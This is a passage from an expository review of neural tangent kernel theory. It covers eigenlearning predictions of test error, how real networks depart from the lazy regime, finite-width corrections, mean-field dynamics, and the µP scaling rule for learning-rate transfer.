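To predict performance on new inputs, theorists replace eigenvectors with eigenfunctions. These are functions $\phi_i$ for which averaging $K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')$ over all inputs $x'$ that might occur gives back $\lambda_i\phi_i(x)$. Any target function the kernel can express is a sum of them, and $v_i$ will stand for the amount of the $i$-th one in the target. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the average test error from the $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, gave it a simpler form by assigning each eigenfunction a learnability between 0 and 1,

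$$\mathcal L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad\text{with } \kappa \text{ set by}\qquad \sum_i \mathcal L_i + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n.$$

The expected test error, for labels with noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$, is then

$$E = \frac{n}{n-\sum_i \mathcal L_i^2}\,\Bigl(\sum_i (1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2 + \varepsilon^2\Bigr).$$

Without ridge regularization, the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples. Each example therefore adds one unit to the total, and eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues get a larger share. Because the total is fixed for a given $n$, a kernel that makes some functions easier to learn must make others harder.

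A small invented case shows the consequences. Take three noiseless training examples and seven eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and four times 0.025. Then $\kappa = 0.1$, and the predicted error depends strongly on which eigenfunction is the target:

| Eigenvalue of the target | Learnability | Predicted test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
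| 0.025 | 0.2 | 1.68 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so on the hardest targets, training on three examples is worse than training on none. This happens because kernel regression fits the few training values with a smoother function than the target. The formula also reproduces the peak of double descent. The fraction in front diverges when the first $n$ eigenfunctions account for all the learnability, because even slight label noise then has a huge effect on the predictions.

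Canatar and colleagues applied the formula to the two-layer NTK on handwritten digits. Telling 0 from 1 takes fewer examples than telling 8 from 9 because more of its target function lies in the top few eigenfunctions. The kernel's eigenvalues are nearly the same for the two tasks. The predicted error curves agreed closely with experiments for both.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* also compares the formula with trained networks. In networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each, the measured errors matched the predictions on artificial tasks and on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of these experiments, agreement remained good down to a width of 20 neurons. The derivations are not rigorous, since they treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which they aren't.

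The same framework can explain the deep bootstrap, a 2020 finding by Nakkiran and co-workers that a network's test error after a given number of training steps hardly depends on the number of training examples, $n$, unless the network has already fitted them all. In kernel regression, stopping training early has much the same effect as adding a ridge. Early in training, $\kappa$ depends on the training time and not on $n$, so the error curves for different dataset sizes coincide. Each curve separates from the others at about the time the theory predicts that dataset size starts to limit learning.

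Kernels also can't learn some functions in practice. One is the parity function, which indicates whether a list of $d$ values of ±1 contains an odd or even number of +1s. When $d$ is odd, parity is one of $2^{d-1}$ functions that share the available learnability under any fully connected network's kernel, and its share is the smallest. With 31 inputs, getting the squared error below 0.25 would take more than 500 million examples.

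### Getting the prediction from real data

One drawback of the formula is that it requires the eigenvalues and the target over the whole data distribution, which nobody has in practice. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, showed that the training data can be enough. They used a rule from 1978, generalised cross-validation, which estimates the test error as

$$\text{test error} \approx \text{training error}\;\Big/\;\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\delta}{\delta+\mu_i}\Bigr)^{2},$$

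where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table $\mathbf K$. The more easily the kernel can fit the training data, the smaller the bracket and the larger the correction.

Wei and colleagues took their kernels from ResNets, ordinary image networks of finite width, some of them with random weights and others trained on ImageNet. The rule was accurate over a wide range of dataset sizes and ridges. Measures based on the size of the fitted weights did badly, and could rise with more data while the true error fell, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found for deep networks. For the ImageNet-trained networks, Wei and colleagues also compared regression with the network's own NTK to two standard ways of adapting it to a new task, and measured these test error rates:

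| Task and network | Linear regression on the last layer | Kernel regression with the NTK | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The fixed kernel captures most of fine-tuning's improvement over the last-layer method. Much of these kernels' quality comes from the earlier training on ImageNet, which the theory takes as given. Wei and colleagues found that pretraining helps by concentrating the new target in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

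Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, avoided the kernel table altogether. They considered rotation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network is one of these. For such kernels the eigenfunctions on real images are close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials, in the directions along which the images vary most. If $\gamma_j$ is the variance of the data along direction $j$, a polynomial with power $\alpha_j$ in each direction has the eigenvalue

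$$\lambda = c_\ell\prod_j \gamma_j^{\alpha_j}, \qquad \ell = \sum_j\alpha_j,$$

where the constants $c_\ell$ depend on the kernel. With variances of 0.5 and 0.1 in two directions, and equal constants, a quadratic function of the first direction has an eigenvalue of 0.25 and a linear function of the second only 0.1. The kernel thus learns the curved function first.

Karkada and colleagues used the variances and correlations of the pixels, and a breakdown of the labels into these polynomials, to predict error curves on CIFAR-5m (an enlarged version of CIFAR-10), on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet. The proof covers only data that follow a bell curve, but real images were close enough for the predictions to work. Because the method needs the true labels, it is better at explaining why a task is easy or hard than at forecasting performance on an unknown task. The researchers also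 found that networks whose representations change during training learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the same order.

### What the kernel is used for now

Halverson calls the frozen kernel a "beautiful, tractable toy" and argues that it can't be the crux of deep learning, because the hidden representations barely change from their random initialisation. Simon and colleagues likewise treat it as a solvable special case in their 2026 argument for a theory of deep learning. It still has several uses.

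The neural tangent kernel can be used to study how a network's architecture affects what it learns easily. A very wide fully connected network in the lazy regime has a rotation-invariant kernel, so its predictions stay the same if one rotates the whole space of images, which mixes all the pixels together. The network therefore gains nothing from the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. In a convolutional network, each neuron reads only a small patch. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality if the target is local, meaning that it depends on small patches of the input. The curse of dimensionality is the explosive growth in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger.

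The kernel is also used to study fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. The linearisation is accurate when the weights change little, and fine-tuning may change them little even if the model isn't especially wide. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi et al. (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that language models are close to linear in their weights during fine-tuning. Where that holds, the kernel value for two prompts gives a direct estimate of how training on one will change the model's answer to the other.

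But near-linearity doesn't explain everything about fine-tuning. In task arithmetic, engineers fine-tune copies of a model on separate tasks, then add the weight changes to the original to try to combine the skills. If the model were exactly linear in its weights, the changes in its output would add up too. Favero found that linearising models makes task arithmetic work better, but that linear fine-tuning isn't why it works in ordinary models.

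The kernel can also help trace an output back to the training data. In the example with labels 3 and 1, the prediction for the new input was 2.27. It would have been 2.40 without the second training example and 0.6 without the first, so the first example influenced the prediction far more. Retraining a large network without each example in turn would take far too much computation, but in kernel regression the effect of removing an example can be calculated with some algebra. *TRAK* (2023) applies this idea to real networks by linearising the network around its trained weights. It compresses each example's gradient with a random projection to make the comparisons practical. Because the gradients come from the trained network, the kernel includes whatever representations the network has learned, unlike a kernel from random initialisation.

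## Where do real networks depart from the neural tangent kernel?

A network follows its neural tangent kernel (NTK) only as long as the kernel stays fixed during training. In practice, the kernel usually changes, along with the network's hidden representations. To see how much this matters, researchers have compared trained networks with their own kernels on the same data.

### Laziness depends on the scale of the output

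Very wide networks are lazy, but the underlying cause is the scale of their output rather than their width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model trained by gradient descent becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor $\alpha$. With a larger factor, the weights move less to fit the data, and over a short enough distance a smooth model is nearly linear in its weights.

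The effect of the scale $\alpha$ is easy to check in the two-weight network. The model is $f(x) = \alpha(w_2w_1 - 1)x$, and both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The task is to learn $s = 1$, so training ends when $w_2w_1 = 1 + 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, each weight grows from 1 to 1.41 and the kernel doubles. With $\alpha = 100$, each weight grows by 0.5% and the kernel by 1%, yet the model fits the data just as well.

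For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a condition that is enough to guarantee laziness:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\bigl\|\alpha h(w_0)-y\bigr\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}\;\ll\;1.$$

Here $h$ is the model before the multiplication, $w_0$ is the starting weights and $y$ is the target. $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights. The left side estimates how much the model's slope will change by the time the output reaches the target. In the two-weight example, it is 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.005 for $\alpha = 100$.

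Wide networks meet the condition because the initial outputs of $N$ random neurons largely cancel, whereas the changes from training can all add up. The effective scale therefore grows as $\sqrt N$ when the sum is multiplied by the usual $1/\sqrt N$. If the factor is $1/N$ instead, the scale does not grow, and the network can keep learning features at any width.

Simon and colleagues reproduced a demonstration by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference. A "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons defines the target, and a "student" with 200 neurons learns to imitate it. The inputs have only two dimensions, so one can plot each neuron's weights as a point and follow its path. When the output factor is 0.1, the student's weights grow considerably and bunch together along the teacher's three directions. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still falls because the lazy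 student fits the target with the random directions it started from.

Two hundred random directions cover the possibilities well in two dimensions but not in 100, where Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training hurts performance. They trained student networks with 50 neurons on 1,000 examples and raised the scale by starting from larger weights. The test loss rose with the scale until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model.

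They also trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with factors from 1 to 10 million. As the factor grew, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. A version with eight times as many channels scored 89.7% on test images in ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. The figures for a widened ResNet were 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps overstate the kernel's weakness, because much of the shortfall came from unfinished training. Parts of the error decayed so slowly that the lazy VGG-11 reached only 61.0% even on its training images.

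### Kernels against networks on CIFAR-10

Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids the problem of unfinished training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found the first efficient way to compute the exact NTK of convolutional networks, including those with pooling, which average the last layer's activations over the whole image. They compared the kernels with finite networks of 1,024 channels, trained without data augmentation or other common aids. The test accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

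| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The kernels outperform the networks at shallow depths, but the networks gain far more from extra depth, and the best network beats the best kernel by about six points. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that the infinite-width theory leaves out.

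Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, looked for the training choices responsible. They first trained networks as the theory assumes, with a small constant learning rate and no regularisation. Then they added ordinary practices one at a time, such as a penalty on large weights and early stopping:

| CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Network trained as the theory assumes | NTK regression | Network with weight penalty and early stopping |
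|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 77.0% | 81.2% |

For fully connected networks, finite width mostly adds noise. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different starting weights raised accuracy to the kernel's level.

Convolutional networks without pooling apply the same filter at every position in an image, which should help them recognise an object wherever it appears. In the infinite-width limit, this weight sharing provably has no effect on the output, so it doesn't improve the kernel. A finite network can benefit from it, but only with training practices that take the network well away from the lazy regime. A penalty on large weights does this by pulling the weights towards zero and so away from their starting values. Learning rates above the threshold for lazy training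 also break the match with the kernel.

These accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, and even at the time they depended on details. Lee and colleagues raised the pooling kernel from 77.0% to 83.2% just by first removing most of the correlations between neighbouring pixels, which brought it within two points of networks given the same processed images. Another group's fixed kernel had reached 89.8%, but it didn't correspond to any network, and its designers had tuned it on the test images.

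### How quickly the error falls with more data

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares how quickly test error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows, because the model that does better at one dataset size can do worse at another. Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and fitted each error curve with a power law $n^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for its infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the network linearised around its starting weights. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times as much for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times as much for the linearised network. Even if a kernel is only slightly worse on a small dataset, its error relative to the network's will therefore grow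 with the dataset.

The network kept its advantage over the kernel when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate moderately, switched off momentum or trained without early stopping. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels in the first layer had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so even the wider one was far from the kernel's behaviour. Since every network must match its kernel at infinite width, adding neurons must eventually reduce accuracy. With 4,000 training images, accuracy first improved with width and then declined towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The theory assumes a width much larger than the number of examples, but nearly all practical networks are narrower than that. Vyas and colleagues chose their two-class image tasks to show that such gaps exist, and do not claim that they occur for every dataset and architecture.

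They also found that the kernel a network has at the end of training kept improving as they trained the network on more images, up to about a million. The features in the kernel therefore come from the data, and a kernel fixed before training can't contain them.

A calculation can explain a gap of this kind. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,000 dimensions and the target is the square of a single coordinate. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, so it gives the same eigenvalue to all 500,499 independent quadratic functions on the sphere. These functions are therefore equally learnable, and their learnabilities can't add up to more than the number of examples. Raising the target's learnability to 0.5 takes at least 250,000 examples. A network that can turn its neurons towards the relevant coordinate only has to find one direction, which is a list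 of 1,000 numbers.

*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) analysed how such gaps depend on the data. Kernels do worst when the inputs vary about equally in every direction, as on the sphere. Their disadvantage shrinks when the inputs vary most along the few directions that matter for the target. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which may be why kernels performed fairly well on CIFAR-10. Simon and colleagues cite several later proofs, mostly from 2022, that feature-learning networks need fewer examples than kernels when the target depends on only a few directions.

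A kernel fixed in advance also can't carry anything over from one task to the next. Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Reboot*, studied networks that store a single image by mapping each pixel's coordinates to its colour. They cut a hole in a photograph of flowers and had a trained network and its infinite-width kernel each fill it in. The kernel was closer to the missing pixels on average, at 12.1 decibels against 9.0 (higher is better), but its fill was a blur, while the network produced something like flowers. On handwritten digits, plain kernel regression reached about 11 decibels. A network that started from weights learned on other digits, with a kernel-based first guess for the new digit, passed 32 decibels after 50 further steps.

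### Does the equivalence hold, and is "lazy" the right word?

In 2025 the argument turned to the theory itself. Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, questioned whether very wide networks match kernel regression in practice. They generated 1,000 data points in 15 dimensions, with labels drawn from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Regression with that kernel is then the best possible predictor. If the equivalence held, a wide network should have done about as well. They trained ReLU networks 10,000 neurons wide on two-thirds of the points, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The average errors on the remaining points were:

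| Predictor | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| Regression with the NTK | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Regression with the untrained network's Gaussian-process kernel | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times as large as the kernel's. A kernel unrelated to neural networks scored 0.104, which was closer to the NTK's score than the trained networks' scores were. Adding a second hidden layer cut the network's error by 7% but barely changed the kernel's.

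This is a warning about practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem of Arora and colleagues. The theorem requires a width that grows as a polynomial in the number of examples and in the inverse of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, a starting output close to zero, and training that runs to the end. Liu and colleagues stopped after 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data, when slowly decaying errors may have remained. They compared only the final errors, so we can't tell whether the networks' kernels had changed or training was incomplete. The close agreement that Lee, Xiao and co-workers found in 2019 involved far fewer examples and averages over many networks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the theorem's assumptions may be too strong to hold in practice.

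They also argue, less convincingly, that an untrained network's kernel should predict worse than the NTK because an untrained network has learned nothing. Regression with that kernel does use the training labels, since it amounts to training the last layer of an infinitely wide network and leaving the other layers random. Lee and colleagues had already found in 2020 that this method often does better than the NTK on images.

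St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the claim that the kernel involves no feature learning. They argue that dividing networks into lazy and feature-learning ones may be too simple. In their experiments, the change in any single neuron of the last hidden layer vanished as the width grew, but the combined size of the changes did not. They also proved that this layer's activations do not stay constant.

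A network's activations can move the same distance at different widths while their relative change shrinks as the network gets wider. If each of 10,000 neurons has an activation of about 1 and changes by 0.01, the vector of activations moves a distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. With a million neurons that each change by 0.001, the distance is again 1. But the vector has a length of about 100 in the narrower network and 1,000 in the wider one, so the relative change falls from about 1% to 0.1%. This movement leaves the similarities between inputs nearly as they were at the start, and a theory of how networks form new representations has to explain much larger changes. Researchers don't agree on a definition of feature learning, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

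As the number of layers goes to infinity, kernel regression with the NTK becomes unable to tell new inputs apart. St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the predictions of an infinitely wide ReLU network remain useful if its depth grows slowly enough with the size of the dataset and training stops at a suitable time.

### Corrections for finite width

One could also keep the infinite-width theory and add what it leaves out. The chain rule that gave the movement of the output also gives the movement of the kernel:

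$$\frac{dK(x,x')}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,K_3(x,x',x_i), \qquad K_3(x,x',x'') = \nabla_\theta K(x,x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'').$$

In a network of width $N$ with the usual $1/\sqrt N$ scaling, the kernel changes during training at a rate set by $K_3$, which is of order $1/N$. At infinite width $K_3$ vanishes and the kernel stays fixed. At finite width $K_3$ also changes, at a rate set by a similar quantity $K_4$, and so on in an endless sequence. Theorists truncate the sequence by keeping terms of order $1/N$ and dropping those of order $1/N^2$ and smaller. The resulting approximation includes effects that are absent at infinite width. The kernel differs between separately initialised networks and changes during training, and the beginnings of feature learning appear.

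The calculation requires averaging many such quantities over the random starting weights, layer by layer, and the algebra is long. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) simplified the algebra with Feynman diagrams, a tool from particle physics. They compare an infinitely wide network to particles that don't interact, and the $1/N$ terms to weak interactions. Each diagram represents one term in the average. A set of rules converts the diagram into a formula and gives its power of $1/N$, and the correction is the sum over all permitted diagrams.

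Guillen and colleagues found that their first-order results agreed with averages over up to a million randomly initialised networks, starting at a width of about 20 neurons. They also proved that for ReLU networks the average of $K(x,x)$, the kernel of an input with itself, needs no correction at any width. Their rules cover only fully connected networks, and they made the comparisons before training. An accurate kernel at the start of training doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what the network will have learned by the end.

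Some theories let the kernel change but hold its higher-order counterparts fixed. In 2022, Vyas and colleagues tested whether this was sufficient by building a model from the starting values of those counterparts. The model performed worse than the network, and the supposedly fixed quantities changed substantially during training.

An expansion in $1/N$ is reliable only while the corrections stay small, which may be enough for a wide network that is nearly lazy. It poorly describes the student network whose 200 neurons turned to line up with the teacher's, or the two-weight network that started at 0.1 and whose kernel grew a hundredfold.

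## Can a solvable theory describe how networks learn features?

An expansion in $1/N$ cannot describe the two-weight network whose kernel grows a hundredfold, but a few lines of algebra solve its training exactly. Theorists have found other models in which the weights change a lot and the mathematics stays manageable. All of them greatly simplify real networks, but this work has given engineers a rule for setting learning rates in large models.

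### Strongest patterns first

In the network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$ with target $s$, call the product $a = w_1w_2$ the strength learned so far. Gradient descent with very small steps moves $w_1$ at the rate $(s-a)w_2$ and $w_2$ at the rate $(s-a)w_1$, so

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (w_1^2+w_2^2)(s-a).$$

The first bracket is this network's neural tangent kernel for inputs of 1. Training leaves the difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$ unchanged. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal, which makes the bracket $2a$:

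$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1+(s/a_0-1)\,e^{-2st}}.$$

The strength reaches half its final value at $t = \ln(s/a_0-1)/(2s)$. From a start of $a_0 = 0.01$, this time is about 0.75 for $s = 4$ and about 2.30 for $s = 1$. The error barely falls at first because the kernel is close to zero, whereas with a fixed kernel it would fall fastest at the beginning.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, extended this to networks with many neurons but no activation function. They took inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and found the input-output patterns and their strengths $s$ by a singular value decomposition of the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, and each output has a correlation of 2.5 with its own input and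 1.5 with the other. The patterns are then the sum, with strength 4, and the difference, with strength 1. If the starting weights line up with the patterns, each pattern follows the equation above and ignores the other:

| Time | Sum ($s=4$) learned | Difference ($s=1$) learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 36% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% |

Smaller starting weights turn this into distinct steps. From $a_0 = 0.000001$, the sum is 90% complete at about $t = 2.2$, while the difference doesn't reach 10% until about $t = 5.8$. For most of the time in between, the loss hardly changes.

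Saxe and his co-authors tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, generated from a branching family tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, although competition between patterns delayed learning a little. A network with tanh activations behaved similarly, but Saxe and his co-authors warned that this probably depends on the task. They also related the result to child development, in which children learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

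The preference for strong patterns appears in many solvable models. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all reinforce it. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, adds that deep linear networks are good models of some self-supervised training, in which the network learns from unlabelled data. They are good models of it even when the training rule isn't gradient descent on any loss.

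A deep linear network can still only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so it can't show how a network forms a nonlinear feature.

### Tracking the population instead of the neuron

Activation functions come back in the mean-field limit. Take one hidden layer and divide its output by the width rather than by the square root of the width,

$$f(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

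and multiply the learning rate by $N$ to make up for the smaller gradients. Each neuron can now move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, which keeps the network out of the lazy regime. At the start the random contributions cancel, and an infinitely wide network outputs zero everywhere.

With the same loss as in the kernel derivation, the incoming weights of neuron $i$ move according to

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -\sum_j r_j\,v_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j,$$

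where $r_j$ is the network's current error on example $j$. The other neurons enter this equation only through the errors, and the errors depend only on the average over all neurons. It makes no difference which neuron has which weights. What matters is the distribution $\rho(v,w)$, the share of neurons at each setting of the weights. Each point of the distribution has a known velocity, so the distribution flows like a fluid:

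$$f(x) = \int v\,\phi(w\cdot x)\,\rho(v,w)\,dv\,dw, \qquad \frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\rho\times\text{velocity}).$$

Physicists use the term "mean field" for situations like this, in which each particle responds only to the average of the rest. Feature learning is then a change in the shape of $\rho$, as when the 200 student neurons bunch around the teacher's three directions. The equation is exact at infinite width, but it usually has no closed-form solution. With many inputs, the practical way to solve it is to simulate a large sample of neurons.

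Analyzing deeper networks takes more mathematics, because a large random matrix connects each hidden layer to the next. The main simplification, which Yang and Hu use below, is that at any time in training the neurons of a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. Dynamical mean-field theory, another tool from physics, describes a typical neuron in each layer as a random process. The process depends on the similarities between activations, averaged over the layer, for every pair of inputs and every pair of training times, and on matching averages for the gradients. Averaging over the process must reproduce these same quantities, so a theorist guesses them, simulates the neurons, recalculates the averages and repeats until the guesses and results agree. This predicts how the representations change during training, but the tables of averages grow with the square of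 both the number of examples and the number of time steps.

### A scaling rule that engineers use

In a deep network, each layer has its own starting spread and its own learning rate, and both may need to change with width. A small example shows what goes wrong with the usual settings. Let $f(x) = \sum v_iw_ix$ with $N = 10{,}000$ neurons, $w_i$ of size about 1 and $v_i$ of size about $1/\sqrt N = 0.01$. A step of gradient descent adds $\theta w_i$ to $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to $w_i$, where $\theta$ combines the learning rate and the error. The factor in front of $x$ then changes by roughly

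$$\theta\sum w_i^2 + \theta\sum v_i^2 \approx 10{,}000\,\theta + \theta,$$

so the output explodes as the width grows. Dividing the learning rate by 10,000 cures that, but each $w_i$ then moves by only about $0.000001\,\theta$ and the first layer never learns.

The remedy is to start the $v_i$ at about $1/N$, divide their learning rate by $N$ and multiply that of the $w_i$ by $N$. Both terms in the sum then equal about $\theta$, and each weight moves by about $\theta$ times its own size.

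Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out such rules for networks of any depth. They considered every way of scaling starting weights and learning rates by powers of the width, and set aside those under which the output explodes or never changes. Each remaining rule has an infinite-width limit, and they proved that in this limit either the last hidden layer's representation changes or training follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The standard settings lead to a kernel once the learning rate is small enough for stability. The maximal update parameterisation (µP) instead lets every layer change as much as it can without an explosion. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field limit. In basic form the rule is:

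| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | independent of $N$ | $\propto N$ | independent of $N$ |
| Hidden | $\propto 1/N$ | independent of $N$ | $\propto 1/N$ |
| Output | $\propto 1/N^2$ | $\propto 1/N$ | $\propto 1/N$ |

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step according to the typical size of its recent gradients. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that µP is the only stable rule of this type that keeps every layer's updates at the size feature learning requires.

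Yang and Hu also calculated the infinite-width limit for two tasks that depend on learned features. One was Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers. They tested these representations on analogies, and the µP limit did better than both the kernel and finite networks. Finite networks approached the µP limit as they got wider. The kernel's representations of American cities and states were practically random, but with µP the two groups separated.

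The practical benefit is hyperparameter transfer. If the best learning rate stabilizes as networks get wider, engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this on networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. Under the standard settings, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, while the best rate at width 128 under µP was also the best at 8,192.

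The same paper reports tests on language models. For BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. The transferred settings gave a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Copying settings from the small model without µP made training diverge. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, they searched on a model 168 times smaller, using 7% of the computation needed for the full training run. The resulting model had a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and was comparable to a GPT-3 model twice its size.

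The GPT-3 comparison wasn't fully controlled. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the µP model had to run at higher numerical precision because it kept diverging. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, don't generally transfer, because the right amount also depends on the size of the dataset.

### Adding layers

Width is only one way to enlarge a network. Modern networks are residual, which means that each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it:

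$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \frac{1}{L^{\alpha}}\,\text{layer}_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. If the contributions are random and independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt L$, so $\alpha = \tfrac12$ keeps it at a fixed size. In the limit of infinite depth, the representation then wanders from layer to layer like a particle in Brownian motion. With $\alpha = 1$ the random parts average out, and only changes that many layers make in the same direction survive. The representation then changes smoothly with depth.

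Combining $\alpha = \tfrac12$ with µP gives Depth-µP, under which learning rates transfer across depth as well as width. But Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, found that transfer failed when each residual block contained more than one layer, as in a transformer. *Don't be lazy* (2025) also points out that a rule can transfer learning rates and still leave some layers in the lazy regime. Its rule, CompleteP, uses $\alpha = 1$ and avoids this. CompleteP made training 12–34% more compute-efficient than the previous best rule. Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which of the two depth limits matters more.

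### Why transfer works better than the proofs suggest

Transfer is useful because, in practice, the best learning rate settles at widths where the loss is still improving. The infinite-width limit doesn't obviously explain this. If a small model is wide enough to behave like an infinitely wide one, a larger model can't do any better, so there is no reason to train it. If the small model is still far from the limit, its best learning rate could be far off too. *Tensor Programs V* left this as a "theoretical puzzle".

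Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges, for deep linear networks trained by gradient descent. One training step on one example contains the main idea. The output of a very wide µP network starts near zero, and after a step with learning rate $\eta$ it is about $\eta Lky$. Here $L$ is the number of trained layers, $k$ the average squared entry of the input and $y$ the label. The output equals the label when

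$$\eta = \frac{1}{Lk},$$

which doesn't contain the width. Terms with higher powers of $\eta$ fade as the width grows. Under the standard settings, the corresponding terms keep growing and the best learning rate falls towards zero.

Hayou extended the proof to any fixed number of steps, but obtained a convergence rate only for the first step, where the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. In his simulations, the gap shrank faster than that beyond a width of 1,024, and he couldn't explain why.

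In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) argue that convergence alone isn't enough to make transfer useful. Suppose the best achievable loss approaches its infinite-width value as $N^{-\alpha}$ and the best learning rate approaches its own limit as $N^{-\beta}$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to depth). Near its minimum, the loss is roughly a parabola in the learning rate, so using the small model's rate raises the loss by about $N^{-2\beta}$. They proved that transfer beats tuning the large model directly only if $2\beta > \alpha$.

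µP doesn't guarantee this. In one of their examples, a network with one hidden layer had to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside or outside a sphere. The best learning rate converged so slowly that transfer had no advantage. In another, the best rate held steady up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped.

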